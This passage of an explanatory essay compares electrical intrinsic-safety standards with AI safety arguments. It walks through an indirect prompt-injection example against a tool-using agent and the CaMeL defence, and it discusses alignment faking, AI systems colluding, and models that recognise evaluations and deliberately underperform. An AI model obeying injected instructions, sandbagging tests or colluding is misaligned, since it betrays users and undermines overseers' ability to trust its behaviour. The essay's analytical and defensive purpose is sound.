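|---|---|
| Which failures may happen? | Those the standard lists for each kind of part, with any voltage up to Um on the ordinary terminals |
| How many at once? | Two countable faults and any number of non-countable ones |
| Which parts never fail? | Infallible parts, but only against the failures named for them |
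| Why would the failures be independent? | The rules on ratings and supply voltage remove some shared causes, and the standard assumes the rest |

Applying these questions to AI is an inference from the standard, not an established method. The argument has the same form but lacks the physical basis, because AI harm has no measured limit comparable to ignition energy.

### An agent that reads hostile text

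An AI *agent* is a language model that can use tools, such as an email account or a database. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email, hoping the agent will read and obey it. Developers can filter the incoming text or train models to resist such instructions, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that these defences generally depend on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee.

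CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind published in 2025, tries to make the wording of the attack irrelevant. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a plan, in the form of a short program in restricted Python. It never sees the untrusted emails or web pages.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores whatever they return as variables.
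3. If the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, a separate *quarantined* model extracts it. This model has no tools, and its answer also becomes a variable.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a rule checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send Bob the message "Meeting at 3pm". An attacker posts an instruction in the channel to forward all the messages elsewhere. The plan has no step for forwarding anything, so the instruction has no effect.

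The attacker could instead post a false address for Bob. A rule that accepts recipients only from trusted sources would stop the message from reaching that address. But it would also block the honest request, because the address comes from the channel in both cases.

Peters-Gill and colleagues define the guarantee formally. An agent has *control-flow integrity* if it never departs from a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The plan fixes which tools the agent calls, and in what order, for every result that earlier calls might return. Hostile text can affect which branch the agent follows, but it cannot add a branch. This holds for any text, so the claim is hazard-agnostic.

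#### What CaMeL has to trust

The first three rows of the next table follow the account by Nikolaou and colleagues. The other three are inferences about what else must go right for the agent's actions to be safe.

| Part | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Text from untrusted tools | May contain anything |
| Quarantined model | May return any value |
| User's request, system prompt and some tools | Trustworthy |
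| Privileged model | Writes a plan that does what the user wanted |
| Interpreter | Follows the plan and keeps every label |
| Rules on tool calls | Block every harmful call that the plan could make |

CaMeL treats the quarantined model much as IEC 60079-11 treats a microcontroller in an ia circuit. The guarantee allows any number of model errors at once, so we don't need to count them or show that they are independent.

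The interpreter is more like the approved resistor that limits the current, because there is only one and nothing backs it up if it fails. A film resistor is exempt because of its construction and a margin on its ratings, but the case for exempting the interpreter is weaker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that Python programs can change the types of their variables and inspect themselves as they run, which prevents strong guarantees about where information flows. The paper recommends a simpler language built for security.

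CaMeL also does not protect against some kinds of harm. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, hostile text on the page can still make the summary false and mislead the user, even when the agent follows its plan exactly.

CaMeL's rules apply to one tool call at a time, so they cannot easily express a requirement such as "close every incident ticket before you finish". In the CaMeLoT extension, Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a diagram of possible states, and a program called a model checker searches every path through it before the agent acts. The diagram lets each loop repeat any number of times, which can lead the checker to reject a safe plan but does not hide a violation. An assessor who assumes the worst non-countable faults likewise risks rejecting a safe circuit to avoid passing an unsafe one.

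#### Results and their limits

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that in earlier tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences and only modestly less useful. They then tested systems in which one agent delegates work to others. In these systems, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded with it on every agent.

The second figure is low but not zero, and the researchers show that the guarantee for single agents does not automatically extend to a group of agents that call one another. Their extended version, which tracks untrusted data as it passes between agents, reduced the figure to 0.0%.

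A label that stays attached to the data serves a similar purpose to the nameplate ratings that let an engineer safely connect a barrier to a sensor.

They also ran five trials of an attack on a database agent protected by CaMeL, and none succeeded. Taken alone, that result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 45%, at the 95% confidence level. The argument from construction gives a better reason to expect the defence to work, because the attack needs a step that the plan doesn't contain.

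### Proofs about a model of the world

CaMeL makes a promise about which tools an agent calls. A more ambitious research programme aims at promises about what happens in the world afterwards. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced from three components:

- a *world model*, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings;
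- a *safety specification*, which describes what must or must not happen;
- a *verifier*, which establishes that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes.

An intrinsic safety assessment is a small example of the same structure. The circuit with its permitted faults is the world model, the ignition limit is the specification, and the assessor is the verifier. The comparison shows where such a guarantee can go wrong even if the proof is correct.

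The catalytic sensors that ignited hydrogen are an example. A proof that their electrical energy was too low to ignite the gas could have been correct and still failed to rule out ignition, because the world model left out the heat of the reaction.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* deals with this by saying that the world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. This is realistic for a circuit, whose important quantities are few and well understood, and it might be for software that controls a valve. Nobody has a comparable model of how millions of people will respond to an AI system's advice.

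Later work tries to learn the world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their surroundings and build a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites research in which the error from this simplification can be measured. A designer who knows the size of the error could leave a margin for it, like the safety factor of 1.5 for sparks.

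A small average error is not enough to make an AI system safe, though. Yu (2026), in the review *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions do not establish safety, because an error anywhere from observation to action can lead to an unsafe decision. A planner can make this worse by searching for the action that looks best. Suppose a model badly underestimates the danger of one action in a thousand. If the errors are independent, a planner that considers a thousand actions has about a 63% chance of including at least one such action, and the error may be what makes that action look attractive.

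Yu also points out that errors can persist through updates. A certified circuit keeps the same parts until somebody repairs it, but an agent that learns as it works may no longer match the model that the verifier checked, so the guarantee needs a rule for when it expires.

### Do AI safeguards fail independently?

If no single protection can support the whole safety claim, developers can use several, an approach called *defence in depth*. It then matters much more whether the protections are independent.

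Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, begin by comparing a hypothetical safety technique that fails 1 time in 100 with ten much worse techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the ten techniques failed independently, they would all fail together only once in 10 billion times. If they always failed in the same circumstances, the probability would still be 1 in 10.

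The beta factor used earlier for diodes covers the cases between these extremes. If 5% of each technique's failures came from a cause that disabled all ten, they would all fail together about 1 time in 200. That is a twentieth of the failure rate of a single technique, but 50 million times the rate if the techniques were independent. Three techniques would all fail about 1 time in 170, so the other seven would add very little. The 5% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the beta factor for AI safeguards.

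#### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai then ask which conditions could defeat several techniques at once. They compare seven *alignment* techniques, which are meant to make an AI system act as people intend, against seven such conditions:

- Safety costs more than developers are willing to pay.
- Capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
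- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure computer code, causes broad misbehaviour.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

Three techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. One uses feedback from people, one uses feedback from another AI system, and one has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai find that they share almost all their failure conditions, largely because they rely on the same training process. A developer who used all three would therefore have fewer than three independent protections.

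Other pairs look more promising. In *debate*, two AI systems argue before a human judge, who rewards the winner. In *representation engineering*, researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty and then adjust them. Dung and Mai think this pair would prevent almost all the failures on their list, but they acknowledge that both techniques still depend on good behaviour carrying over to new situations.

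The paper describes its analysis as exploratory, and it relies more on argument than on measured failures. It records only whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how likely that is, so it is more like the list of permitted faults in IEC 60079-11 than a table of failure rates. It is still useful because developers can see which combinations of techniques offer little protection before anyone has good data.

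#### Models that make the same mistakes

A related question is whether different language models give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they checked how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

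| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these shared origins. This gives us less reason to expect that better models will also be better at catching one another's mistakes.

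These figures measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are not beta factors, because they don't measure how often both models are wrong at the same time. If a developer uses a second model to check the first and treats agreement as a pass, about 60% of their joint errors on the Helm questions would get through, compared with a third if the wrong answers were random.

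Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use language models to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, the figure stayed at around 20%. Some of this agreement may be legitimate, since good judges would also reject the same unsuitable applicants. But the result shows that decisions made separately can be far from independent.

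*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably pick out the correct answer.

The comparison puts voting at a slight disadvantage, because nobody knows which model is best until someone has marked the answers. Exam questions are also only a rough guide to safety failures. Still, a developer who claims that two AI checkers are independent should have to measure their independence on the failures that matter, rather than point out that different companies made them.

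### Systems too weak to do serious harm

The closest AI counterpart to a circuit with too little energy to ignite gas is a system that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, even if it behaves badly.

The AI company Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk from its models and sets out an argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others concern how likely various forms of misalignment are and whether the company could limit the harm. Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the analysis covers enough of the ways in which harm could occur. IEC 60079-11 has no equivalent clause, but its users make the same assumption.

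METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

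Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's checks.

The disagreement over reasons matters because the reasons determine how long the conclusion holds. Good safeguards might also protect against a more capable model, at least for a while, but a conclusion based on limited capability has to be checked again for each new model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already given limited capability as one reason for agreeing that the risk was low for Claude Opus 4.

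By November 2026, one safety margin looked thin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk that AI could speed up AI research. With much greater access to Anthropic's data than before, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

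#### Measuring the most a system can do

An assessor can calculate an upper limit on the current from a circuit, but a test of an AI system normally gives only a lower limit on its abilities. The system can do at least what it did in the test, and a better prompt, a new tool or more time might reveal further abilities.

Unlike a resistor, an AI system may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari describes Anthropic's warning that its models might notice evaluations more consistently than researchers believe and could deliberately underperform.

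This is also a common-cause problem. Anthropic relies partly on evaluations to support both its claim about hidden capabilities and its claim that severe, unknown misalignment is very unlikely. If models recognise the evaluations, both claims become weaker. To its credit, Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, but both claims still depend partly on the evaluations.

### Can anyone list the ways an AI system fails?

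One encouraging reading is that once a developer writes down its assumptions, other people can challenge them. Anthropic's numbered claims gave METR something specific to disagree with. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then prepared an updated review and expected the public version of the report to change too. The IEC's committee faced a similar challenge when experiments undermined its exemption for small lithium cells.

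A claim that an AI system is safe may state its assumptions clearly and still miss most of what matters. A large language model has no short list of failures like a resistor's, and researchers keep finding new ones. In 2025, for example, they found that training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which a careful list from 2024 would probably have left out.

Researchers and critics also disagree about what AI failures are like. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, discusses research by Anthropic staff which found that a model's errors vary more from one attempt to the next as tasks get harder. The researchers expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Kinne objects that their method needs a known right answer for each task, so it cannot show whether a system stays grounded in reality where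 no such answer exists.

If the researchers are right, repeating a task and comparing the results should catch many errors, because a scattered error seldom occurs twice. This need not contradict the finding that different models make the same mistakes on the same exam question, since the researchers' result is about repeated attempts by a single model. A developer would need to know which kind of error is more common in the actual job before relying on a second answer as a check.

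The open-ended reading is more convincing for the inside of a model. But it doesn't rule out every claim that a system is safe whatever goes wrong, because a designer can avoid relying on the unpredictable part, such as the software in an ia circuit or the quarantined model in CaMeL.

This works only if a simple component can stop the AI system from causing the harm. A bank could let an agent prepare payments while separate software refuses any transfer above $100 or to an unknown account. The bank could then defend a claim that no large transfer will go through, even if it knows nothing about how the agent fails. A developer could not make the same kind of claim about an assistant that gives medical advice, because the advice itself can be harmful and no simple component can recognise bad advice.
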